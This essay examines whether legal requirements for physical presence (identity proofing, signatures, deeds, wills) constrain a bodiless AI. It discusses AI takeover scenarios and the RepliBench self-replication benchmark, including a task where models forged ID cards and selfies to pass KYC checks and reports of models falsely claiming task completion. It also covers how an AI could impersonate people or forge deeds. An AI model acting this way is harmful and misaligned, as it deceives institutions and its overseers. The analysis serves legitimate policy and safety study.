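# Legal requirements for physical presence and whether they constrain an AI that can only communicate

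## What a physical presence requirement is

A physical presence requirement is a rule that a person must be in a particular place for a legal act. Most legal acts no longer have one, so people can sign contracts, move money and register companies from home. But some jurisdictions still require a voter to go to a polling booth, a witness to be beside someone who signs a will, or a bank customer to bring a passport to the counter. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules to prevent fraud and to settle later disputes about who agreed to what. The rules now also figure in an argument about artificial intelligence, because an AI system can write, speak and pay but cannot appear in person.

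Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped to found modern AI, argued in 2023 that an AI that is good at manipulating people can get them to pull levers for it. In remarks reported by MIT Sloan, he said this means "you can invade a building in Washington without ever going there yourself". The online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the case at more length in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* It argues that an AI with an internet connection can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do, and can pay, blackmail, trick or ask people to do the rest, much as some crime bosses have run their empires from prison. The supplement's examples from existing systems are modest: some language models planned a storytelling event and invited humans to it, and another caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that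 did not exist. Both episodes involved gathering a crowd, and neither produced a signature, an oath or a vote that a court would recognise.

Will Rinehart's essay *Human-by-Law* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, responds to an op-ed in which Mark Zuckerberg imagined a world where everyone has a superintelligent lawyer. Rinehart asks what good that would be when a human lawyer has to file the motion. He thinks engineers put too much weight on intelligence as the scarce resource. Success in business and law often depends on the ability to work through procedures and institutional relationships, and he cites research that attributes lawyers' advantage to this ability rather than to their knowledge of the law.

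Hinton and Rinehart are partly addressing different questions. Hinton is concerned with an AI that wants control and will manipulate people to get it, while Rinehart asks how deeply AI will change an economy whose members mostly follow the rules. Their questions overlap when an AI wants something that only the legal system can give. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to become "consumers of law" that use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with others. An AI that wants a registered title or a court judgment, and not just a building full of people, has to complete the formalities that produce one.

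*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the same book's supplement, argues that humans would lack the leverage to enforce property rights against much abler AIs, and compares this to a city where the law gives mice all the big decisions. If the comparison is sound, presence requirements matter only while clerks, registrars and judges can still refuse an application and enforce the refusal. They can today, so it still matters what their refusals achieve.

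### Three terms

A *presence requirement* is a rule under which an act is valid, or accepted, only if a human body is at a certain place. An act can be accepted without being valid, or the reverse. A family may take a will for genuine and act on it even though the law treats it as void because no witness was in the room. A bank may turn away a customer who has a legal right to an account if she will not come to the branch. The bank's rule is also a presence requirement, although no statute imposes it.

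A *communication-only AI* is an AI system that can write, speak, appear on video, use software and make payments, but has no body and controls no robot. This case is deliberately narrow. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that a sufficiently capable AI would take over robots by hacking or persuasion, or be given them by companies that take pride in being bold. A robot could turn a key in a lock, but it would not satisfy a rule that requires a human being in the room.

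*Friction* is the cost, delay, record and exposure that a requirement adds to an act without forbidding it. Someone who must go to an office to sign pays for the journey and waits for an appointment. The office logs her name, a camera may record her face, and she faces an official who may ask an awkward question. This doesn't stop an honest signer, but it may deter a dishonest one or leave a trail that leads back to her.

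### What else institutions ask for

Institutions often require physical presence along with other conditions, and it is easy to mistake the effects of those conditions for effects of physical presence.

One of these is identity. To register a company in the United Kingdom, each initial shareholder must put a name and address on a form. ACAMS Today, a magazine for specialists in financial crime, points out that AI agents have no formal way to get an official name and address, whereas humans and companies get theirs from public registries. Nobody has to travel to complete the form, and the shareholder need not be human, since one company may found another.

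Other rules require a human but do not specify where that person must be. According to Rinehart, seven US states passed laws in the past year that require human involvement in decisions about insurance coverage or reimbursement. The person involved could presumably work remotely.

A licensing requirement also differs from a physical presence requirement. Rinehart describes a North Carolina case in which a federal district court upheld a state restriction on drone operators because their maps and models amounted to "surveying", which requires a licence even when a human does it. Rinehart's example of a lawyer with a motion to file also concerns a licence, since the court requires the name of someone entitled to practise, and US federal courts accept most lawyers' filings electronically.

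Another requirement is that someone can be held liable. When a corporate officer certifies a regulatory filing, the regulator has a person to pursue if the filing is false. An AI cannot fill that role. In a 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, observed that AI systems have no separate legal personality and so nobody can sue or prosecute them (reported in Legal Cheek, *Should AI be given legal personhood?*, 2025).

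An ordinary lock is an example of a physical presence requirement on its own. Someone has to be there to turn the key, but it opens whether or not they have a licence or use their real name.

Rinehart sorts the roles that law reserves to humans into five kinds. Few of them need a body in a given place.

| What the law reserves to a human | Rinehart's examples | Must the human be at a certain place? |
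|---|---|---|
| Acting in a licensed occupation | Physicians, architects, plumbers, pharmacists | The licence alone does not demand it |
| Staffing an operation | Two crew members on a US freight train | Yes, on the train |
| Making the operative decision | A doctor gives the final diagnosis after an AI has summarised the evidence | No |
| Controlling a machine | A pilot and copilot in a commercial aeroplane | Yes, in the cockpit |
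| Bearing responsibility | Officers certify filings; a broker-dealer supervises its trading algorithms | No |

Licensing is the broadest category, since by Rinehart's figure about a fifth of all jobs require formal certification. Many licensed people work on site, but usually because the task requires it rather than the licence. A plumber, for example, comes to the house because the pipe is there. The train and cockpit rules do require a person to be in a particular place, but they govern how a machine is operated, and no legal act depends on them for its validity. If a freight train runs with one person aboard, the railway has broken a staffing rule, but the train still arrives. Rinehart's essay is good evidence that the law reserves many roles for humans, but much weaker evidence that AI is kept out of them because it lacks a body.

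### Why the law insists on form

A presence requirement is usually part of a legal formality, meaning a set way of doing an act, such as under seal, in a signed writing or before a witness. Formalities govern how people make an agreement, not its content. They can look perverse because a court may refuse to enforce an agreement when the people making it skipped a step, even if nobody doubts what they meant.

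Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, gave the standard explanation of legal formalities in his 1941 article "Consideration and Form". The article is about *consideration*, the rule that a promise binds only if the other side gives something in exchange, but his account applies to formalities in general. *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy* (Kennedy, 2000) sets out the three functions Fuller assigned to them: evidence, caution and channelling, which means distinguishing acts that have legal force from those that do not.

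A house sale shows all three. Suppose Anna is selling her house to Ben, and local law lets her transfer it only by a deed she signs in front of a witness.

Five years later, Anna claims the signature is not hers. Ben can call the witness, who watched her sign. The witness's testimony serves the evidentiary function, which a notary's certificate could also serve.

The cautionary function takes effect earlier, before the deed is signed. Anna might impulsively tell Ben on the telephone that the house is his. To transfer it, she has to get the deed, find a witness and sign, and in that time she may notice that the price is too low. CALI's *Bargain or Gift?*, a chapter of a contracts casebook, lists deterrence as a separate fourth function. It differs little from caution, because a formality deters Anna by making her stop and think.

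The deed serves the channelling function by marking the point at which the house changes hands. Anna and Ben have spent weeks exchanging offers, surveyors' reports and friendly emails, some of which sound rather final, but Ben's lender, his insurer and the tax office can rely on the deed without reading the emails.

For each type of situation, Fuller asked whether the circumstances already provided enough evidence, caution and clarity to make the formality unnecessary. According to Kennedy, Fuller concluded that courts could enforce some promises that fail the consideration rule, such as a written guarantee of someone else's debt in a business setting.

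The same test suggests that the human body is easier to replace for some purposes than for others. A genuine video of Anna signing is probably better evidence than a witness's five-year-old memory of it. Any unmistakable electronic step could mark the transfer. Caution is harder to reproduce, because travelling somewhere and signing in front of a stranger slows people down in a way that clicking does not. None of the three functions involves excluding a party that has no body, so when a presence requirement stops an AI, it does so as a side effect. Within Fuller's scheme, a legislature that finds another source of evidence and caution has no reason to keep requiring physical presence.

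### Four questions about any presence requirement

Presence requirements vary a good deal in strictness. The answers to four questions settle how much a particular one demands.

1. Whose body must be there? It may be the person whose act it is, a witness, an official or a key holder. Anna's deed needs two people in one room, and Ben is not one of them.

2. Will video do? Some rules speak of "presence", or of an act "before" someone, and leave it open whether a live video link counts. A legislature can settle the point in a sentence, and the requirement then stops being one about place.

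3. May another person stand in? The law often lets one person, the principal, authorise another, the legal agent, to act for him or her. (A legal agent in this sense is never an AI system.) Some acts are non-delegable, which means that only the named person may perform them. Casting one's own vote is the usual example.

4. What follows if someone breaks the rule? The act may be void, so that in law it never took effect. It may instead stand until a court undoes it at the request of someone with the right to complain. Or it may be perfectly valid and only harder to prove.

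The last answer matters most to anyone who means to cheat. Kennedy calls the penalty for a missing form "the sanction of nullity", which applies however clear the parties' intentions were. An act that stands until somebody challenges it is much more useful to a wrongdoer than a void one, because the wrongdoer can use the money or the house in the meantime. A breach that only affects proof has no effect until there is a dispute.

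### No body and no legal capacity

If a communication-only AI took Anna's place and tried to sell the house in its own name, it could not sign in front of a witness because it has no body. If the legislature changed the rule to accept signatures over live video, the AI could produce a convincing face and an electronic signature. The sale would still fail, because only a person can own property and the law does not count an AI as a person. The AI therefore faces two separate barriers, its lack of a body and its lack of *legal capacity*, which is the standing to hold rights and to perform acts that the law recognises as one's own.

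In England the second exclusion follows from the general law. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, starts its statement on liability for AI harms from the premise that AI has no legal personality. Several American states have written the point into statute. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), published by The Regulatory Review, criticises these laws as premature and lists those enacted in Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. By June 2026 Oklahoma's House of Representatives had passed a bill by 94 votes to 2, and others were pending in five more states. One of the pending bills, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them personhood. It would also make it unlawful to marry an AI system or to appoint one to a management role in a company,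 according to LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year* (2025).

Having a body is separate from having legal capacity. A ten-year-old can attend the signing in person but in England cannot hold legal title to land. A company has no body and acts through people, but it can own houses. Parliament could put an AI in the same position as a company. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the Law Commission thinks it unclear whether any present system is advanced enough to warrant legal personality, but expects the option to come up more often. An AI with that status could own the house but would still need someone to be physically present with the witness.

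An AI's lack of a body is also noticed sooner than its lack of legal capacity. A clerk behind a counter would see at once that no one was there, but a lack of capacity is invisible on a screen. ACAMS Today warns that an AI agent could impersonate a human to open a bank account remotely. A bank deceived in this way would have accepted a customer whom the law does not recognise, and it would find out only later, if at all.

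An AI's inability to own a house is weak evidence that presence requirements constrain it, because its lack of legal capacity would be enough to prevent ownership. A better test is a case in which a person or company with full legal capacity is the named party and the only thing missing is someone to appear in person.

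## Proving identity in person

Identity proofing establishes that an applicant is the real person they claim to be before an organisation issues an account or a credential. The applicant usually has full legal capacity, unlike the AI in the house sale, so the remaining question is whether they must appear in person.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes detailed rules for proving identity. The current version is *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63A-4) by Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025). NIST wrote it for federal agencies and the firms that check identities for them, but other organisations may adopt it voluntarily. Its examples of people who should be reliably identified range from bank customers to those who change how fast a dam releases water.

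In the guidelines, a "person" is always a natural person. A company cannot go through identity proofing, and an AI cannot do so in its own name. The AI would have to pass as a human, real or invented.

### From documents to a credential

Suppose Maria, a US citizen, wants an online account with a federal agency. The organisation that checks her identity, which NIST calls a credential service provider, first collects one or two pieces of identity evidence, along with her name, date of birth, address and a government number such as her Social Security number. It uses these to distinguish her from everyone else it serves.

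The evidence can be a document or an account with a phone company or bank. NIST grades it as fair, strong or superior. Fair evidence comes from an issuer that followed formal procedures to check the holder's identity. Strong evidence also carries a photograph or other biometric, and a regulator or public body oversees the issuer. Superior evidence, such as an electronic passport, contains data that the issuer has signed cryptographically. The holder must also have gone through an attended enrolment with the issuer that "confirmed their physical existence".

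The provider then validates what it has collected by checking whether the evidence is genuine and the details are correct. Software can examine an image of a driving licence, a trained employee can look at or handle the licence itself, and a computer can check a cryptographic signature. The provider also compares Maria's details with official or other reliable records and must confirm that she is not dead.

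The licence could be genuine but belong to someone else, so the provider next verifies that Maria is its rightful owner. An employee or a program can compare her face with the photograph. Depending on the evidence, she may instead be able to log in to the bank account she has offered as evidence or return a code that the provider sends to an address on record. NIST does not let providers verify identity by quizzing applicants about their personal history, although they may use a quiz as an extra check for fraud.

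Finally, the provider opens an account and binds a credential to it, such as a security key or an app on Maria's phone, which she will use each time she logs in. The provider also sends a notice to an address it has validated, so that Maria has a chance to find out if somebody else has enrolled as her.

Most of this work concerns records, and a communication-only AI can fill in a form or upload an image as well as Maria can. The AI has difficulty with the step that links the records to a living body, and how strict that step is depends on the level of assurance.

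### The three assurance levels

The detailed rules are in NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, a chapter of the same guidelines.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the applicant is | At home or on site | At home or on site | On site only |
| Whether an official takes part | Optional | Optional | Yes, in the room or by video |
| Evidence | One piece of any grade, with conditions on fair evidence | One fair and one strong, or two strong, or one superior | Same as Level 2 |
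| Biometric sample | Optional | Optional | The provider must collect and keep one |
| What NIST wants to limit | Automated mass enrolment, invented identities, misuse of stolen personal data | Also targeted attacks, basic forgery, stolen documents, basic deception of staff | Also advanced forgery and deception, and applicants who later deny enrolling |

Maria can reach Level 1 without showing her face to anyone. She could offer her phone account as evidence, give details that match government records, and return a code sent to the phone. These steps make it hard for a program to enrol thousands of invented people, because they would not appear in the records. The steps offer less protection against someone who has both Maria's details and her phone.

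At Level 2 the provider needs more evidence, and in a remote check it must verify that Maria owns every piece of it. The obvious method is to compare faces, but she may instead be able to log in to an existing account, unlock a digital credential on her own device, or return a code sent by post. She can do all of this from home, with or without an official on a video call.

Level 3 adds a visit, an official who deals with Maria directly, and a biometric sample that the provider keeps. It requires no more documents than Level 2. The sample helps if she loses access to her account or claims that she never enrolled, so it serves the evidentiary function that Fuller assigned to legal formalities.

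Other people may help Maria prove her identity but cannot do it for her, even at the levels where nobody has to travel. At Levels 1 and 2, a provider may accept an *applicant reference*, someone who vouches for a person without adequate documents, perhaps after a disaster. The reference must pass identity proofing at the same level or a higher one, and does not act on the applicant's behalf. An interpreter may also help.

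### A visit without an official in the room

At Level 3 Maria has to be on site, but the official can take part over video while she sits at a kiosk the provider controls. NIST used to call this supervised remote identity proofing. A live official must attend while Maria presents her evidence and the provider checks it, and must be able to see everything she does. Scanners built into the kiosk read her documents, and trained technicians periodically inspect the kiosk for tampering.

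An official can verify Maria's identity to Level 3 by video when she is at a kiosk but not when she is at her kitchen table, because the provider controls the kiosk and owns its camera and fingerprint reader. At home, Maria would use her own camera, and the provider would have to judge whatever it sent.

Control of the camera matters because an attacker can insert false images between the camera and whatever examines them. Temoshok and colleagues report that many emerging attacks combine this technique, called *digital injection*, with generative AI. They consider every type of remote proofing vulnerable in some way, including a live video session with a trained official. Live capture of documents and tests for a live face make these attacks harder but, they say, do not deal with every case.

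Providers that work remotely must therefore also look for signs that the images did not come from a genuine camera, and analyse the images for manipulation. For video sessions, they must also train officials to notice forged media and ask applicants to make unpredictable movements.

NIST's performance limits also allow some failures. Software that inspects documents may accept up to one in ten fraudulent documents and reject up to one in ten genuine ones. A remote system that tests for a live person must accept fewer than 7% of the impostor attempts in its tests. These limits apply to single components, and an impostor normally has to get past several, so they do not give the failure rate of a whole check. The warning about injection does not include an estimate of how often such attacks succeed.

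An official in the room can also check Maria's fingers for putty or glue before taking her prints. Officials at attended sessions, remote or on site, must be trained to recognise coercion and deception, and on site they need a discreet way to raise the alarm. But Temoshok and colleagues note that staff who take part in decisions may collude with an applicant, so the provider also needs controls on its own employees.

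### Codes sent by post

NIST accepts a much simpler method at Level 2. The provider confirms Maria's postal address with an authoritative source and posts a code to it. If she returns the code, the provider treats that as proof that the evidence is hers. NIST recommends this as an option when face comparison fails or an applicant has little access to technology.

NIST justifies posted codes on the grounds that they deter high-volume attacks reasonably well and lengthen the time before an attacker gets anything of value. Someone who wants to enrol as ten thousand people needs access to post at a great many addresses and has to wait for the letters. NIST acknowledges that relatives and close associates can intercept a letter, and it advises organisations that face a serious risk of this to offer other methods or add controls.

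The rule-maker wants the friction that the delay creates. The method is also close to a presence requirement, because somebody has to be where the letter arrives, but nobody checks who opens it. A communication-only AI would need someone to open the envelope, and anyone in Maria's household could do that. The posted code therefore does more to limit how many identities an AI could claim than to stop it from claiming one.

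### Where a visit is still required

The U.S. Department of State (2025) still requires first-time passport applicants and anyone under 16 to appear in person. The same rule applies to people whose last passport was issued before they turned 16 or more than 15 years ago, and to anyone whose passport is lost, stolen or damaged.

Maria would apply for her passport at a post office, a library or a local government office. The U.S. Department of State's *Apply for Your Adult Passport* tells applicants to bring physical photo identification and physical evidence of citizenship, and rules out electronic birth certificates. The clerk then sends the papers on. The department says they may take two weeks to arrive, and routine processing takes another four to six weeks. The officials who decide on the application may never see Maria, so they depend on the clerk to confirm that the papers belong to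 the person who brought them.

The United Kingdom now requires company directors to verify their identity, but they do not have to do so in person. Companies House (2025), the registrar of UK companies, wants to make it harder for people to use fictitious names or false identities. According to the government page *Verify your identity for Companies House*, the requirement began on 18 November 2025, with a twelve-month transition period. It also covers "people with significant control", who are roughly the owners behind a company.

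New directors have to verify their identity before taking up the post. Existing directors confirm that they have done so when the company files its next confirmation statement, according to the government's *Notice served on bogus directors as Companies House changes come into force*. Think Digital Partners' *Companies House sets deadline for ID verification* (2025) reported an official estimate that 6 to 7 million people would need to verify their identity by mid-November 2026.

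Most applicants can prove their identity from home. GOV.UK One Login, the government's sign-in service, lets them use an app, answer security questions, or enter their details online and then go to a Post Office. Companies House's *Making identity verification simple secure and trusted* (2025) reports that the app's check takes under two and a half minutes on average. A passport application takes weeks.

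In NIST's scheme, an in-person visit raises the level of assurance. But for British directors, it is one of several ways to get the same result, and is useful to someone without a suitable phone.

The security questions are a weaker link to a body than a visit or a face comparison. NIST would not accept them as verification, because the answers are information that a communication-only AI could type in if it had them. The British service may well run other checks in the background, so this does not show that an AI could pass.

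The European Union is taking a different route with the digital identity wallet, an app that holds official credentials. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity* that the regulation behind it, eIDAS 2.0, mandates this infrastructure across the Union, but that it serves citizens and was never meant for AI agents. A wallet makes an identity easier to use online, but the citizen must still first prove who she is.

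Banks have their own version of identity proofing, usually called a "know your customer" or KYC check. Many banks do this remotely by asking applicants to photograph an identity document and their own face. Under NIST's rules, an account at an institution with a legal duty to identify its customers can count as fair evidence of identity, so an account that Maria opens from home may later help her enrol somewhere else. An impostor who deceived the bank could use the account to deceive other organisations in the same way.

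### One visit and years of remote use

Suppose Maria gets her first passport at 25 by going to a post office in Ohio. A few years later she moves to Manchester and becomes a director of a small company. The British service accepts a biometric passport from any country, so she can prove her identity online. She then receives a personal code, which she links to each company role she holds. Companies House expects that she may share the code with people she trusts to file on her behalf. When her passport expires, she may be able to renew it without appearing in person, because she got it as an adult less than 15 years earlier.

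Maria appeared in person before an official once. Every later identity check depends on that visit and on the assumption that the person using the passport or the code is Maria.

Organisations work this way because checking a body takes much more effort than checking a credential. Once a provider has bound a security key to Maria's account, it checks that she controls the key each time she logs in. At Level 3, the provider has to hand over or enrol the first credential during an attended visit. If it does so outside the original session, it must first match her biometric sample with the one it already has. This links the credential closely to her body at the start, but NIST does not require providers to take new biometric samples later, though it permits them to.

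An AI that operates an existing account does not need to go through identity proofing. This already happens with ordinary business software. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat AI agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared access keys, and the rest use credentials originally issued to people. This requires no deception, because the organisation knows that an AI is using the account.

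Requiring a visit at enrolment limits how many accounts exist and whose names are on them, but it does much less to limit who uses them afterwards. To control use as well, a provider would have to repeat the check for each important act, which would remove most of the convenience of having an account.

### What personhood credentials would add

Some researchers have proposed a *personhood credential*, which would let people show a website that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer would give each person at most one. Someone could then join a discussion forum under a pseudonym, and its operators could be confident that the account was not one of a thousand run by the same program.

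Ordinary identity proofing already includes a search for duplicates, because the provider has to match each applicant to a single individual. But to do this, the provider collects the applicant's name and government number, which a forum has no good reason to know. A personhood credential would let a person prove that she is one human being without revealing anything else about herself.

The proposal depends on human bodies being scarce. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can copy them and run many instances at once. They argue that nobody can enforce a rule that an instance must be unique unless it is tied to particular hardware. An issuer that ties credentials to human bodies avoids this problem, as long as it can tell that a body is present when it issues a credential.

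That condition means issuers must again choose between a remote check and a visit. Enrolling people remotely exposes an issuer to the forged media that NIST warns about, while insisting on a visit creates a new presence requirement, which is inconvenient for people who live far away or cannot easily travel. Several competing issuers would also weaken the limit of one per person, unless they found a way to compare their records without exposing the people in them.

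Even a perfect enrolment process would not control how the credential was used later. The credential would prove only that a human being once received it, so Maria could still let an AI write her posts. It would still limit the number of accounts, because an AI would need a thousand people to obtain a thousand of them. Whether it could find them would depend on how many people were willing to lend their identities.

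### RepliBench and the simulated customer check

There is some direct evidence on whether AI systems can fake the link between an identity document and a person's body. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government organization that tests advanced AI, published *RepliBench*, a benchmark for *autonomous replication*, meaning an AI system's ability to spread copies of itself across the internet. *RepliBench* divides this into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running outside human control.

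The institute built 20 evaluations to measure these abilities. Its announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. All the tests ran in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. In one, the model had to sign up for a cloud-computing account. In another, it had to pass a know-your-customer (KYC) check by producing a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity card that would deceive a simple checking system.

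The institute tested seven leading models. The best of them scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, on a measure that counts a success if any of ten attempts works. The models were good at navigating computing providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed the KYC evaluation completely, and many of the identity cards they produced were far too crude to pass. The institute concluded that models would face significant barriers to traditional finance "without human enablers".

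The institute predicted that later models would score substantially better, and image generation had already improved by the time the results came out. Even for the models tested, a low score may reflect unwillingness rather than inability. Across RepliBench, some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not begun, refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped steps that seemed unethical.

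Aggregate scores rose. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on them, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The report mentions identity checks as an example of what RepliBench tests but gives no separate score for them, so it is unclear whether performance on the KYC task improved. According to the institute's summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, models did best at obtaining computing power and money. They still had trouble installing copies of themselves and keeping them running.

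The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists no further RepliBench results up to October 2026. The institute's only specific finding on identity checks is therefore about eighteen months old. Models have changed a great deal since, so the finding does not show that current systems cannot produce a convincing face and document.

Success on the KYC task also does not establish that an AI could pass the checks at a well-defended bank. The institute warns that its tests simplify real actions, and it describes the checking system in this one as simple. A remote check that followed NIST's rules would add live capture, analysis for forged media and a comparison with official records, where an invented person should not appear. The task also provides no evidence about Level 3, because it never required anyone to go in person to the provider's own equipment.

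## Handwritten signatures, witnesses and wills

A signature shows that someone accepted a particular document. The legal requirements for a signature are much less strict than NIST's requirements for an identity check, although people often expect a signature to prove identity too.

### What counts as a signature

English courts ask whether the person who made a mark meant it to authenticate the document. The Law Commission's *Electronic execution of documents*, which summarises a 2019 report, lists marks they have accepted, including an X, initials, a stamp of a handwritten signature and the words "Your loving mother". Courts have also accepted a name typed at the bottom of an email and a click on a website's "I accept" box.

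Anyone can type Anna's name at the bottom of an email, so the typed name is little evidence of who typed it. If Anna denies signing, a court has to look at other evidence, such as whose account sent the email and what she did afterwards.

Most contracts don't need a signature; Anna can sell Ben her bicycle in a conversation. The exceptions go back to the Statute of Frauds, a seventeenth-century English act that required signed writing for certain contracts. Window + Door's *The Validity of Electronic Transactions and Contracts* gives a surviving American example, a rule about sales of goods for $500 or more.

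Some businesses still ask for a *wet signature*, made by hand in ink on paper. The signer can do this at home and post the page, so it does not require them to be in a particular place. An AI that can only communicate would still need a person to write the signature.

### E-SIGN and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

In the 1990s many American statutes still required paper records. A study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found more than 2,500 state laws that made people keep their cancelled cheques. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (1999), which drafts model legislation for the states, cited that study when it wrote the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA). The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

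Congress passed a federal counterpart, E-SIGN, in 2000. Under its main rule, in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, a court may not deny effect to a signature or contract "solely because it is in electronic form". The rule covers transactions in interstate or foreign commerce. A state may replace it by adopting UETA, or by passing its own rules that are consistent with E-SIGN and do not favour one technology.

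Under both statutes, a private party such as a seller can insist on paper and a handwritten signature. E-SIGN leaves people free to refuse electronic signatures, and UETA applies only when the parties have agreed to deal electronically, though a court may infer that agreement from their conduct.

Both statutes leave out wills and most of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law behind American rules on cheques, bank transfers and secured loans. They do cover sales and leases of goods. The longer list of exceptions in E-SIGN, set out in the U.S. Code (2023), also includes:

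- adoption, divorce and other family matters under state law;
- court orders, notices and official court documents;
- notices that a utility will cut off service, that a lender will foreclose on someone's home, or that health or life insurance benefits will end;
- notices of dangerous product defects;
- papers that must travel with hazardous materials.

UETA's own list of exclusions is shorter, though it adds a separate model act on computer information and any laws that a state chooses to name. UETA applies only to dealings between two or more people in business, commerce or government, so an act that someone performs alone, such as making a will, would usually fall outside it even without an exclusion.

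If a document falls under an exception, these statutes do not apply to it, and other law determines whether it needs ink or a witness. Few of the exceptions concern physical presence. For example, a notice about a defective product has to reach the product's owner, but nobody has to watch the manufacturer sign it.

Land is not on either list. E-SIGN expressly covers the sale of real property, and UETA's drafters considered excluding real estate but found no good reason to.

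### Qualified signatures in the European Union

The EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014 also prevents courts from rejecting a signature merely because it is electronic. It gives one type, the *qualified electronic signature*, the same legal effect as a handwritten signature. Member states must recognise qualified signatures based on certificates issued in other member states.

To create the signature, the signer needs a certificate from an approved provider and either a secure device or a remote service that performs the same function. Cryptography links the signature to the certificate and reveals any later change to the document. The signer must also be able to keep sole control of the signing key.

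Before issuing the certificate, the provider must check the applicant's identity, either in person or through a high-assurance electronic identity, an existing qualified certificate, or another method that an independent assessor has approved. A single check supports many later uses, as with Maria's passport.

A qualified signature replaces the pen and nothing else. If national law also requires a witness or a notary, the signer still needs one.

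### Contracts that software makes

E-SIGN and UETA both provide for *electronic agents*, meaning programs or other automated means that act without an individual reviewing what they do. An electronic agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The comments on UETA call it a machine and a tool of the person who uses it.

Under Section 14 of UETA, the electronic agents of two parties may form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did. An electronic agent may also form a contract with a human, for instance when a customer clicks a button knowing that a shop's computer will then complete the sale. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* shows the same wording in force as state law.

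The drafters were thinking of ordinary business systems. In one of their examples, a car maker's computer orders parts when it receives information that meets preset conditions, and the supplier's computer confirms the order and processes the shipment. A contract normally needs intention, but nobody at either company has thought about this order. The drafters answered that the necessary intention comes from the decision to program and use the machines.

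When companies' software signs a contract, the contract binds the companies. Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic signature belongs to a person if it was that person's act, and according to the comments, that includes the work of the person's software. A business owner is bound whether she types her name on an emailed purchase order, has an authorised employee type it, or lets a computer issue the order automatically. The drafters wanted to prevent anyone from attributing the signature to the machine.

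E-SIGN's provision, section 101(h), is narrower. It stops a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", according to the U.S. Code. Other law determines whether it is. In both statutes, a "person" can be a human, a company or another legal entity, so software does not qualify.

Suppose Ben, who lives in Ohio, tells an AI assistant to buy a boiler. The assistant chooses one, and the shop's software accepts the order. Ben and the shop have a contract, although neither Ben nor anyone at the shop has seen its terms.

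If the assistant orders ten boilers by mistake, Ben has to rely on the terms of the contract and the general law of mistake. UETA gives an individual a right to escape an error he makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the system gave him no chance to correct it. He has to report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions about returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. That right would cover Ben's own typing errors, but not an error made by his software.

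UETA's drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming. They also foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. Under the statutes, a contract can therefore form without human review, but it remains unsettled how far Ben is responsible for an assistant that ignores his instructions. This question matters more now that software can negotiate.

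If an AI used Ben's account without his authority, the shop might point to his password as evidence that the order was his, and he could respond with evidence of forgery or hacking. If he succeeded, the contract would bind neither him nor the AI. An AI with no user could still pay for a boiler and perhaps receive it, but it could not sue if the boiler never arrived, because it lacks legal capacity.

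### English deeds

A deed is a more formal document than a contract. English law generally requires a deed to transfer land, create a legal mortgage, or make a binding promise for which the other side gives nothing. An individual who makes a deed needs a witness.

The Law Commission (2019) interprets the law as requiring the witness to be physically present when the person signs, even if both use electronic signatures. The law firm Mayer Brown (2019) explains that a witness therefore cannot watch over a video conference. Under this interpretation, Anna and her witness may sign on the same phone in one room, but not on two phones in different towns.

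The Law Commission recommended that an industry working group look for solutions to the practical and technical problems of video witnessing, and that the government then consider changing the law. The government accepted the Commission's legal conclusions in March 2020.

English companies can already sign a deed without a witness in the room. Two directors, or a director and the company secretary, can sign for the company instead. They need not be in the same place (Mondaq, 2019). If Anna's house belonged to her company, she and a fellow director could each sign from home.

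The witness to an individual's deed is a private person, often a neighbour or colleague, and no official watches the signing. The recipient later sees only the signatures and the witness's details. An AI could type Anna's name and invent a witness, and the recipient might not notice. The deed would be a forgery, and it would fail if Anna challenged it and nobody could produce the witness. The witness requirement stops a forgery from being accepted only if someone tries to contact the witness first.

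### Wills

A will requires more people to be present than a deed does. The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) sets out the English rules, which have hardly changed since the Wills Act 1837. The will must be in writing, and the testator (the person making the will) must sign it in the presence of at least two witnesses, who must then sign it too. Another person may sign for the testator, but only with the testator's authority and in the testator's presence.

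A court can judge a will only after the testator has died, perhaps decades after the signing, so the person who knows most about it cannot give evidence. The witnesses have to give it instead. A gift to a witness, or to a witness's spouse or civil partner, has no effect, which gives the witnesses less reason to lie.

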